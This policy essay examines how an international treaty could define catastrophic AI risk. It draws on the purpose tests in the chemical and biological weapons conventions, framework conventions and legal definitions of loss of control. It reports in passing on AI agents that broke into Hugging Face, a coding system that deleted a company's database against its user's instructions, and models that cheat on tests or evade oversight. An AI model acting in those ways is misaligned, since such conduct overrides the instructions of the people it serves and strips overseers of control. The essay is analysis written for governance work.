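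3. Do the type and amount fit that purpose? The exemption holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

The table applies these steps to some invented cases.

| Holder and chemical | Stated purpose | Do type and amount fit? | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waterworks with 20 tonnes of chlorine | Disinfecting water | Yes | No |
| A militia with the same 20 tonnes | None; it plans to gas a town | Not relevant | Yes |
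| A defence laboratory with 5 grams of sarin, a nerve agent | Testing gas masks | Yes | No |
| A defence laboratory with 5 tonnes of sarin | Testing gas masks | No | Yes |

In the last case, inspectors don't need to prove the laboratory director's intent, because testing masks doesn't require 5 tonnes of nerve agent. The chlorine cases are harder because the waterworks and the militia hold the same amount of the same substance. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written after the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, concludes that chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone deliberately releases it to harm people or animals.

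Article II also covers shells and other devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and its definition applies to the chemicals and the devices "together or separately". A shell designed for nerve gas therefore counts as a chemical weapon even when it is empty.

### The schedules

Inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so an annex to the convention contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need particular attention. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

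| Schedule | Commercial use | Example | Ordinary use of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin | None of significance |
| 2 | Some, but not in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Water-based inks and plastics |
| 3 | Often large quantities | Phosgene, a choking gas | Foams, plastics and medicines |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules rank chemicals partly by danger and partly by how much trade strict control would disrupt. Armies killed people with phosgene in the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls, because industry needs so much of it. Triethanolamine, also in Schedule 3, is a precursor of a blister agent and an ingredient of personal care products. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, describes both chemicals' ordinary uses.

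Chlorine isn't in any of the convention's schedules, but the ban still covers chlorine that a militia intends to use as a weapon, because Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose. When the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 with effect from 2020, they widened the inspections, but the ban already covered those agents. Inspections also extend to some plants making organic chemicals that no schedule lists, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention.

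### The biological convention

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This part of the definition doesn't use the word "intended", so an official would ask whether the stock makes sense for peaceful work, whatever its owner had in mind. Intention matters in the second part, which covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

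The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules and no inspectorate. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, November 2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the attempts to add a system of checks. Work began in the early 1990s, negotiations on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, and efforts largely stalled for the next two decades. A working group set up in 2022 has not reached consensus.

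Accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention tend to go unresolved because it has no inspectors. In 1996 Cuba said the United States had dropped a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, on its farms from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the convention didn't cover insects. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine in the UN Security Council of hosting American-backed weapons programmes, and other governments rejected the claim as disinformation. Bijl and colleagues regard the difficulty of proving hostile intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness.

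### Why the wording has lasted

The best argument for copying both definitions is that they have covered a great deal of new science without amendment. The biological definition dates from 1972, about forty years before the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but Bijl and colleagues point out that it covers weapons made with CRISPR. It also covers gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and pathogens designed by an AI system. All of these use biological agents, so the purpose test applies to them, and the parties have never had to decide which techniques to add.

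An experiment by the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals shows the same advantage in chemistry. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum describes it in his section of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). As a thought experiment, researchers took the company's AI model for designing medicines with low toxicity and used it to look for high toxicity instead, starting from the nerve agent VX. The model produced 40,000 virtual molecules, most of them previously unidentified, and some had a higher predicted toxicity than VX. A list-based ban would miss any molecule that nobody had thought to include. Under Article II, making any of these molecules as a weapon would break the convention, whatever the amount.

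Some chemists doubt that such designs matter much, because existing agents are deadly enough and easier to make. But OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report from the working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, warns of future threats that the schedules may not cover, and recommends using AI tools to map the chemicals that resemble known agents. None of its 16 recommendations proposes changing the definition of a chemical weapon. The advisers treat AI as a problem for monitoring, which suggests they think the ban is already broad enough.

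The convention's record is evidence that its definition is broad, but not much evidence that governments and armed groups obey it. Both have used chemical weapons this century, in Syria for example, although the definition plainly covered what they did. Pearson, in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, calls the criterion a central element of the convention, but his concern is how to put it into practice.

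The definitions also had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack, because "toxic chemical" and "biological agent" describe physical things whose effects on the body don't change much. A nerve agent kills in the same way today as it did in 1950. A given AI model's capabilities depend on the software around it, how long it runs and what other systems it can reach, all of which change from year to year.

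### The clause rewritten for AI

The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil took some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it relies on a compute threshold instead of a purpose test. A closer copy of Article II might read:

> Each party shall prohibit any AI model able to help cause mass death or destruction, and any computing hardware held to train or run such a model, unless the holder intends it for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes.

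The words "able to help" are deliberately broad and set the clause's initial scope, as "toxic" does in the chemical convention. Even a translation program would be covered at first, as household bleach is under Article II, but its ordinary purpose would then exempt it. The clause would not need a FLOP threshold or a test score.

### Whose intention counts

A government's nerve-agent factory and the army that stores its output usually serve one plan, so it rarely matters whose intention an inspector considers. But an AI model often involves several parties. The developer trains it, another company may run it, and strangers use it for their own purposes. The result of a purpose test therefore depends heavily on which of them the word "holder" refers to.

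| Case | If the developer's intention counts | If the user's intention counts | If the state's intention counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist plans a gas attack with a commercial chatbot | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An army uses a published model to design a pathogen | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A state secretly owns a drug company and takes its chemistry model for weapons work | Depends on whether the owner or the staff count as the developer | Covered once the weapons work starts | Covered |
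| A company loses control of a model it trained for office work | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A definition based on the user's intention covers the most cases and suits published models quite well. A downloaded model would be lawful on a student's computer and prohibited on a terrorist's, much as chlorine is lawful for treating water and prohibited as a weapon. But with a hosted chatbot, the company holds the model and has innocent intentions, even if the user doesn't, so drafters would have to regulate access as well as possession.

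The company would then have to work out what its users intend. Blum gives the example of a person who asks an AI system for a better way to spray pesticide, using as little as possible. A farmer and someone who wants to spread a nerve agent could ask the same question. A human supplier has this problem too, but can ask to see the farm to check the buyer's purpose.

The third row adapts another of Blum's warnings. A state could run a shell company that claimed to use AI for drug development, or buy a struggling start-up and keep it going as a front. The employees might never learn the company's real purpose, so every one of them could honestly describe a peaceful one to inspectors.

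Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer by forbidding states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. An AI treaty could place a similar duty on developers, but a company that unknowingly helps a terrorist may not have assisted them in the legal sense.

### Types and quantities of AI

For poisons, the amount is often the best evidence of purpose, because large-scale chemical warfare takes hundreds or thousands of tonnes. (Blum thinks that such warfare has probably gone for good, and that a few grams or kilograms are enough for an assassination, so this evidence is becoming less useful even in chemistry.)

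An inspector can learn almost nothing from how many copies of an AI model someone holds, because one copy is enough to do harm and the holder can make another thousand in minutes.

Type is more useful than quantity for judging purpose. Suppose a firm that sells accounting software has a model trained on data about how viruses spread between people, with its safeguards removed. The firm would have to justify having the model, because its business doesn't explain it. A vaccine company could easily explain why it had the same model, but it would still have to justify removing the safeguards.

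The number of chips is the closest equivalent to tonnes of chemicals. Suppose a bank says that its computers check payments for fraud. If it handles 10 billion payments a year and each check takes a billion operations, it needs 10^19 operations a year, which one H100 could finish in under three hours. A bank with 10,000 H100s would have far more than its stated purpose requires, like the laboratory with 5 tonnes of sarin.

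The same reasoning fails for the companies that matter most. A popular chatbot service might really need 100,000 H100s to answer its customers. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft ban on training, in about three hours, or 0.03% of a year. The number of chips would be consistent with the permitted purpose, but the company would still have ample capacity for a prohibited one. A quantity test would therefore expose a small holder with an implausible story more easily than a large company or a government with a national chatbot.

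### The permitted purposes

Three of the Chemical Weapons Convention's four permitted purposes could in principle go into an AI treaty with little change. Peaceful work would be the easiest to carry over, though almost every developer would claim it.

An exemption for protective purposes is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory testing gas masks needs a little nerve agent and an army planning an attack needs a lot, so the quantity distinguishes defence from offence. Scale doesn't make that distinction in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a network's flaws for its owner can find just as many for an attacker. The clause would have to let defenders hold a model like GPT-6 Astra, and inspectors would have little evidence of its purpose beyond the holder's word.

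Law enforcement is already a contentious permitted purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Blum expects that states could develop incapacitating chemicals while claiming they are for riot control or medicine. Police uses of AI would lead to similar disputes over which purposes are permitted.

The military exemption would need rewriting. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows armies to use a toxic substance, such as a rocket fuel, as long as they don't rely on its toxicity as a method of warfare. Governments could agree to that because most had decided they could do without poison gas. They have reached no comparable agreement on military AI. If an AI treaty allowed all military purposes except causing mass death, the parties would have to say how many deaths they meant, as they would with a harm trigger. They would also have to decide whether nuclear-armed states could use AI to maintain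 their warheads, since warheads are designed to cause mass death.

### Harm without a hostile purpose

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. If the convention had existed then, Article II would not have made that chemical a weapon, because the company was using it to make pesticide and kept amounts that suited that purpose. Governments leave such accidents to other laws, and a treaty against chemical weapons can reasonably exclude them.

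A treaty on catastrophic AI risk can't define the risk by purpose, because loss of control is one of the two main dangers the treaty exists to address. A developer that loses control of a model will almost always have had a permitted purpose. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and testing is research, so a purpose clause would not have covered them before or after the break-in.

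Similarly, the OPCW's advisers note in their report that people can undermine the convention with AI tools unintentionally, through ignorance, lack of expertise or too much trust in automated answers. Drafters might try to cover such cases by counting the AI system's own aims as an intention. Inspectors would then need a reliable way to determine those aims, and the definition would still miss a system that pursued a harmless goal by dangerous means.

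### Models with every purpose

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have many uses outside war. Chlorine also has many uses, but a particular tank goes to either a waterworks or a militia, and an inspector can track it.

A general AI model serves all its purposes at once. The same chatbot may be writing school essays, checking contracts and advising a poisoner. If the clause required every use to be permitted, a single criminal customer would make the model a prohibited weapon. If it considered only the main purpose, no commercial model would be covered, however useful it was to poisoners. Drafters could apply the test to each use separately, but the clause would then govern acts rather than models, and would work like a list of prohibited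 uses with one very general item.

### What inspectors would check

An AI treaty with a purpose clause would still need something like the Convention's schedules of chemicals, because inspectors need to know which buildings to enter. The obvious candidates are the measures other treaty drafts use to define the risk: a compute threshold, a test score or a list of dangerous specialities such as virology.

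Gaps in a compute threshold would do less damage in a treaty that also defines the risk by purpose than in one that relies on the threshold alone. A dangerous model trained below the threshold might escape routine inspection, but using it as a weapon would still break the treaty. Other governments could accuse the developer's government of a breach without first amending the threshold.

The three-level structure may not carry over as well to AI. In chemistry, the deadliest substances have almost no commercial use, so states could accept very strict limits on Schedule 1, including a cap of one tonne per country, at little cost to industry. The most capable AI models, by contrast, have the most customers. By the logic of the chemical schedules, a leading general model would belong with phosgene in Schedule 3, under the lightest controls. Schedule 1 would cover only unusual models, such as one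 trained solely to design pathogens, which hardly anyone would build openly.

The OPCW's advisers also recommend listing indicators of misuse, such as making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", unusual patterns of questions on chemical-design platforms, and anonymous access for sensitive questions. These indicators are reasons to look more closely, but none of them proves a purpose.

### Asking for a justification instead

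Since intention is so hard to prove, drafters could leave it out and use the biological convention's approach:

> Each party shall prohibit AI models and computing hardware of a type, or on a scale, that no permitted purpose justifies.

The bank with 10,000 H100s and the accounting firm with the virus model would both have to explain why they have them, whatever their directors intended. Requiring that explanation is easier than making an inspector prove a secret plan.

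Bijl and colleagues propose a way to turn that kind of test into an assessment. They would score each biological facility on technical risk, oversight by its leaders, negligence and transparency. Each score would run from tier 1, which is good practice, to tier 4, which suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous carelessness. The average would give the facility's overall tier, and a tier 4 result could lead to an international investigation. Inspectors would look at visible evidence such as safety plans, staff training and whether the stored samples match the research. A high tier would not be a formal accusation that a country is making weapons, which might make governments more willing to accept inspections.

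Averaging the scores is a weakness. A secret but well-run weapons laboratory might score 4 for technical risk and 4 for transparency, but 1 for oversight and 1 for negligence. Its average of 2.5 would place it only halfway between a facility that is probably peaceful with some poor habits and one that clearly breaks safety rules. An AI version would work better if one very bad score could trigger an investigation by itself.

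This approach covers some of the accidents that an intent test misses. Under the framework, a laboratory with no emergency plan gets a bad score even if everyone there means well. An AI company that gave experimental agents unmonitored access to the internet could also get a bad score before any of them escaped.

Defining the risk by purpose works less well for the largest danger. A company building a superintelligent system could say that it wanted to cure diseases and that a bigger model would cure more of them. Its purpose would be permitted, and the scale would fit that purpose. A treaty could stop the company only if "justifies" meant that the benefit outweighed the danger, or that no safer system could do the job. Bijl and colleagues include something like the second idea, since their technical indicator counts against a laboratory that uses a high-risk agent where a safer one exists.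 In biology, inspectors could compare the two agents using published data on how each infects people. Nobody has equivalent data for an AI system more capable than any yet built.

One purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention requires no evidence of intention or benefit. The convention counts a plant as a weapons factory if it makes an unlisted chemical that can be used in weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Inspectors can estimate a country's demand for a pesticide ingredient from its farms and factories. An upper limit on peaceful demand for computation is much harder to estimate, because any country with spare chips can find additional peaceful uses for them.

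Bijl and colleagues accept that their system would need trained auditors and agreed evaluation methods, neither of which exists under the biological convention. Governments may also resist the visits because they fear espionage.

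## Leaving catastrophe undefined at the start

All five kinds of definition above miss some dangers or cover some harmless work, and negotiators could spend years choosing between them. Some writers propose that governments commit now to general duties or a new institution, and decide later what counts as a catastrophe.

### General duties first, definitions later

A framework convention is a treaty in which states first accept broad obligations, then negotiate protocols (further agreements attached to the convention) that make those obligations specific. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast this with separate treaties that each govern one issue and have no later protocols. They think a framework convention may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI.

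The usual model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties promised in March 1985 to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but set no limit on any chemical. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which listed eight chemicals and set a timetable for halving the use of five of them.

Governments that wanted to cut ozone-depleting chemicals and those that doubted the need could both sign the Vienna Convention in 1985, because it didn't commit anyone to a cut. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and diplomats already had a treaty to which they could attach a protocol. Governments disagree about AI in much the same way, and a convention would give them a treaty to build on after the next serious incident.

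The UN climate convention of 1992 shows how long it can take to define a term left undefined at the start. Its parties set out to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. They formally agreed on a figure of 2°C in 2010 and put it in a treaty in 2015.

The difference arose partly because a few companies made the ozone-damaging chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. AI falls somewhere between the two. Only a few companies build frontier models, but they have no substitute to sell, and their governments want the models.

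The ozone and climate conventions both fixed their subject at the start and left the numerical limits for later. The ozone negotiators knew which layer of the atmosphere they were protecting and annexed a list of suspect chemicals for scientists to study. The climate negotiators knew they were dealing with greenhouse gases. A convention against "catastrophic AI risk" that didn't define the term would leave both the subject and the limits for later.

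Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid treaty with a wide scope but strong, specific duties on issues where states already agree. Going by what governments signed in autumn 2026, those issues might include outside testing of frontier models and reporting of serious incidents. Both would need definitions straight away, so the hybrid would postpone fewer definitions than it first appears to.

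The Council of Europe's AI convention is already a framework convention, and it has no catastrophe clause. It covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that this includes a catastrophe, since mass death violates the right to life. But the convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with those rights. It therefore mostly excludes military AI and laboratories' unreleased models, two likely sources of catastrophe.

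### An institution first

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments ran the first global network of communications satellites.

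Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Drafters would then have less need to say which private systems are too dangerous, because members could decide by vote.

The draft treaty in the note's appendix still needs definitions. It defines a "safe" model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control, and that can't help rogue actors with plans that carry "catastrophic risks", such as new bioweapons. The definition of "safe" therefore relies on the word "catastrophic", which is undefined.

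The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition. The price condition is awkward because a system could come to meet it without any change in its abilities. If an AI system did a specialist's work for $100 an hour and the specialist charged $90, it would fail the definition for that task, but it would pass if cheaper chips cut its cost to $80.

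The draft would also require members to get the project's approval before training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and to show that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. Aguirre proposed a ban above the same threshold, but the draft would let the project change that number.

The voting rule for moving the threshold matters a great deal. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds, and the note's list of them includes amending the treaty but not moving the threshold. On a plain reading, then, the United States could widen or narrow the treaty's scope by itself. Allies who already share intelligence might accept that, but China, which the draft invites to join as a non-founding member, probably would not.

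Intelsat started under interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent ones took effect in 1973. Forethought's draft would also start with interim arrangements, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Nine years of interim rules did Intelsat little harm because a communications satellite doesn't become more dangerous while governments negotiate. Under Forethought's plan, governments could still be negotiating up to five years after the project had built the technology they were supposed to govern.

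### Objections to any catastrophe clause

Other critics oppose a catastrophe clause no matter when governments write it, some because they think it neglects harm AI is already doing. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said the letter's concern with hypothetical future dangers distracted from exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

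The objection is stronger for a treaty, because a country with no frontier laboratory would be using its diplomats' time on a danger it may think remote. A clause that covered only events that killed at least a million people would do nothing for the Barbadian bank in Mottley's example.

Defenders of a narrow treaty can answer that it doesn't prevent other treaties. Few people criticize the Biological Weapons Convention for not covering malaria, for example. But small foreign ministries can staff only a few negotiations at once, and powerful states may lose interest in other treaties once they have the one they wanted. A fair compromise would keep the scope narrow and offer poorer countries something else for joining, such as access to testing laboratories or help after a cyberattack.

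The other objection is that no wording can stay narrow, because governments will stretch it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that they agree on the meaning. A term's meaning can therefore widen without an amendment to the treaty. Chin's definition of catastrophe includes "severe disruption to the social and political global order". A government that wanted to ban a chatbot because protesters used it to organise could claim to be preventing such disruption.

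A government could stretch a vague adjective much more easily than a specified number of deaths, which is a good reason to avoid vague adjectives. The case against leaving "catastrophe" undefined is even stronger, since a government could then choose its own meaning from the first day.

### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Nearly all the international agreements on AI safety this autumn left their main terms open.

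| Agreement | Who backed it | Key words | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Union | "when capability thresholds are crossed" | The thresholds |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Trump and Xi | "serious incidents" | What counts as an incident |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Trump and six companies | "we believe each company should" | Standards and best practices |
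| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | "serious cyber and AI control incidents" | How to classify incidents |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Britain, for the G20 | "AI does what we want" | The text itself |

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when thresholds are reached. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at the launch.

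Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's founders did begin with a definition of the nuclear materials concerned, such as plutonium-239, in their 1956 statute. As with ozone, the amount came later, when inspectors began working to a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

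The American and Chinese governments use different names for AI. After the September summit, the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Chinese accounts still use "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while MIRI's drafts and the Sanders bill use "superintelligence" for a far more powerful technology that nobody has yet built. If a treaty banned the unsupervised use of "super intelligence" without defining it, one party could apply the ban to today's chatbots and another could say that it covered nothing in existence.

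The two governments had planned a further exchange by November. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue, and mentioned a direct channel for "serious incidents". The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control. Neither that article nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session of the dialogue or a definition of an incident, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange.

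Bessent described one new understanding in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He said the leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but both phrases are vague. An officer who switches on a drone swarm in the morning is arguably involved in everything it does that day, and each army would decide for itself which of its actions were major.

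The White House Accord uses weaker verbs than the others. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments objects to "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards. A precise definition of catastrophe would make no difference, since the accord doesn't oblige the companies to prevent one.

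The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the most detailed of these texts. The signatories name the two main dangers, misuse "in the cyber and CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] domains" and loss of control, but define neither. They also refer to "large-scale damages", "serious harm" and "systemic risks" without saying how these differ. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, "systemic risk" has a legal meaning under the EU's AI Act. Bahrain and Japan would have to settle on their own definitions.

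Developers who signed the Paris Call promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". Read literally, the promise doesn't cover a model that has escaped, which is when people would need it most. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and "what its scope could be", openly leaving its scope undecided. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

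Britain's plan is the least developed. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice a failure and intervene. Voters can understand that, but a treaty would have to specify whether "we" means the developer, the user or the government. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

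### The cost of waiting

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact in November 2027 but concedes that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

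Delay also makes it harder to agree on a fair definition of an incident. At present neither the United States nor China knows whether the next escaped AI agent will come from its own laboratories or the other's, so both have some reason to want a fair definition. After an escape, the government whose company made the agent will want a narrow reading and the other a wide one. They would argue about the word during the hours when the channel was supposed to be useful.

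In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham said the attackers used AI tools, though the authorities hadn't identified them. If investigators traced the attack to a model running on a company's servers abroad, Britain might call it a serious AI incident, while the other country's government might call it an ordinary crime committed with software. The Paris declaration, which Britain signed, wouldn't settle the disagreement.

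Waiting has advantages. The ozone negotiators knew much more in 1987 than in 1985, and a number written too early can do harm. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a FLOP limit would become about sixteen times too loose in two and a half years, the time between the Vienna and Montreal agreements. This is a strong reason to set numbers later, but a weak reason to leave out the kind of system or event the treaty covers, because that is less likely to change in two years and is the part governments would dispute in a crisis.

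Drafters could limit the cost of waiting with a fallback clause:

> If the parties have not adopted a protocol defining "serious incident" within two years of this convention's entry into force, the definition in Annex 1 applies until they do.

A government that wants the term left undefined only has to stall, unless the treaty has a clause that applies the definition in the annex when the parties fail to agree. The drafters would still have to write that definition before anyone signed, but governments might argue less over wording that they could replace. Because a government that liked the annex definition would also have a reason to stall, it would have to be a definition that every party could tolerate and none would want to keep.

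## Writing loss of human control in binding words

An annex defining "serious incident" would have to cover AI systems that people can no longer control, the hardest danger to put into words. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes loss of control as "quite slippery".

Other industries use "loss of control" in too many ways to help define it in a treaty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found that it can mean a car skidding off its driver's intended path, nuclear fuel going missing, or an outsider getting hold of personal data. This range is a problem because a state interpreting a treaty has to start from a term's ordinary meaning, and "loss of control" has several.

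### Degrees, intent and enforcement

Control comes in degrees. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, and that one group may control a situation while another has lost control of it.

Suppose a supermarket's AI agent orders 500 crates of milk when the manager asked for 50. The manager has lost control of one order but still runs the shop. If every supermarket in the country relied on such agents and nobody remembered how to order food without them, people would have lost control of something far more important, even if every agent did as it was told. By the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, such losses have been possible for a long time, so a treaty would need a cut-off for which losses count.

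Stix and colleagues offer one. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, like human extinction.

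The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The scheme is meant to measure both severity and persistence, but it uses the same damage estimate for both, so it can't distinguish a short event from a long one that costs the same. It also leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a world in which everyone was alive but no government could overrule its AI systems would have no clear place on the scale.

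A graded scale doesn't settle when a treaty duty begins. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that runs up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so officials could argue for weeks about which level a system had reached.

Intent is another difficulty. A court can ask what a person meant to do or what a company's directors knew, but an AI system is not a legal person and may have no intention that the law recognises. Some official wording implies intent anyway. MI5's director general warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library, and California's SB 53 also refers to a model evading control. A developer could argue that a system that malfunctioned had not evaded control.

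A treaty could define deception without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, defines it as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". Inspectors could check a system's records against a definition like this.

The worst case may leave nobody to enforce the rule. Treaties depend on governments to complain, inspect and demand compensation, and a government that had permanently lost power to an AI system could do none of these. A ban that applied only once recovery was impossible would also be useless earlier, because while anyone was still trying to regain control, the responsible government could say that nobody had proved recovery impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the related point that emergency response plans are for events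 from which people can recover, and that governments can only try to prevent the others.

### Existing definitions

The International AI Safety Report has one of the narrowest definitions of loss of control. Its 2026 edition describes scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left unclear whether a situation would count if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 wording includes such cases but gives no figure for "extremely costly". The definition deliberately excludes the misbehavior of today's systems, and the chapter also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily.

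The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much broader. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the loss can be temporary. Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably includes failures that already happen, such as a model cheating on a test. They also mention a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The code's drafting chairs call it a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, so its wording is not binding, though the duties in the Act are.

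Under SB 53, a model can create a catastrophic risk by evading the control of its developer "or user". Because of the "or", a chatbot that a user tricks into ignoring its developer's safety rules has arguably evaded control, even though it is doing exactly what the user wants. This causes little trouble in SB 53 because the law's harm threshold excludes nearly all such cases. A treaty that borrowed the phrase without the threshold would cover all of them.

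The broadest definition is in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". A system need only do one of these things:

- behave contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviate from rules set by its designers or operators;
- alter rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
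- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals that differ from its designers' or operators';
- subvert oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Read literally, the first item covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when a user asked for 100. Only the last item mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies that the other six also require harm, but the text doesn't make this explicit. The breadth causes few problems in the bill, where the definition mainly determines what the Department of Energy tests for, and developers' duties depend on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If a treaty used this definition and required developers to shut down a system after any loss-of-control scenario, they would have to shut down chatbots every day for minor errors.

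China does not seem to have a binding official definition. The International AI Safety Report lists China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) among non-binding guidance. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *How China Is Preparing for the Risk of AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. The closest wording with Chinese backing may be in the statement that the IDAIS scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025, which refers to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". This wording resembles the International AI Safety Report's definition, so it could be a starting point for a text that both governments might accept.

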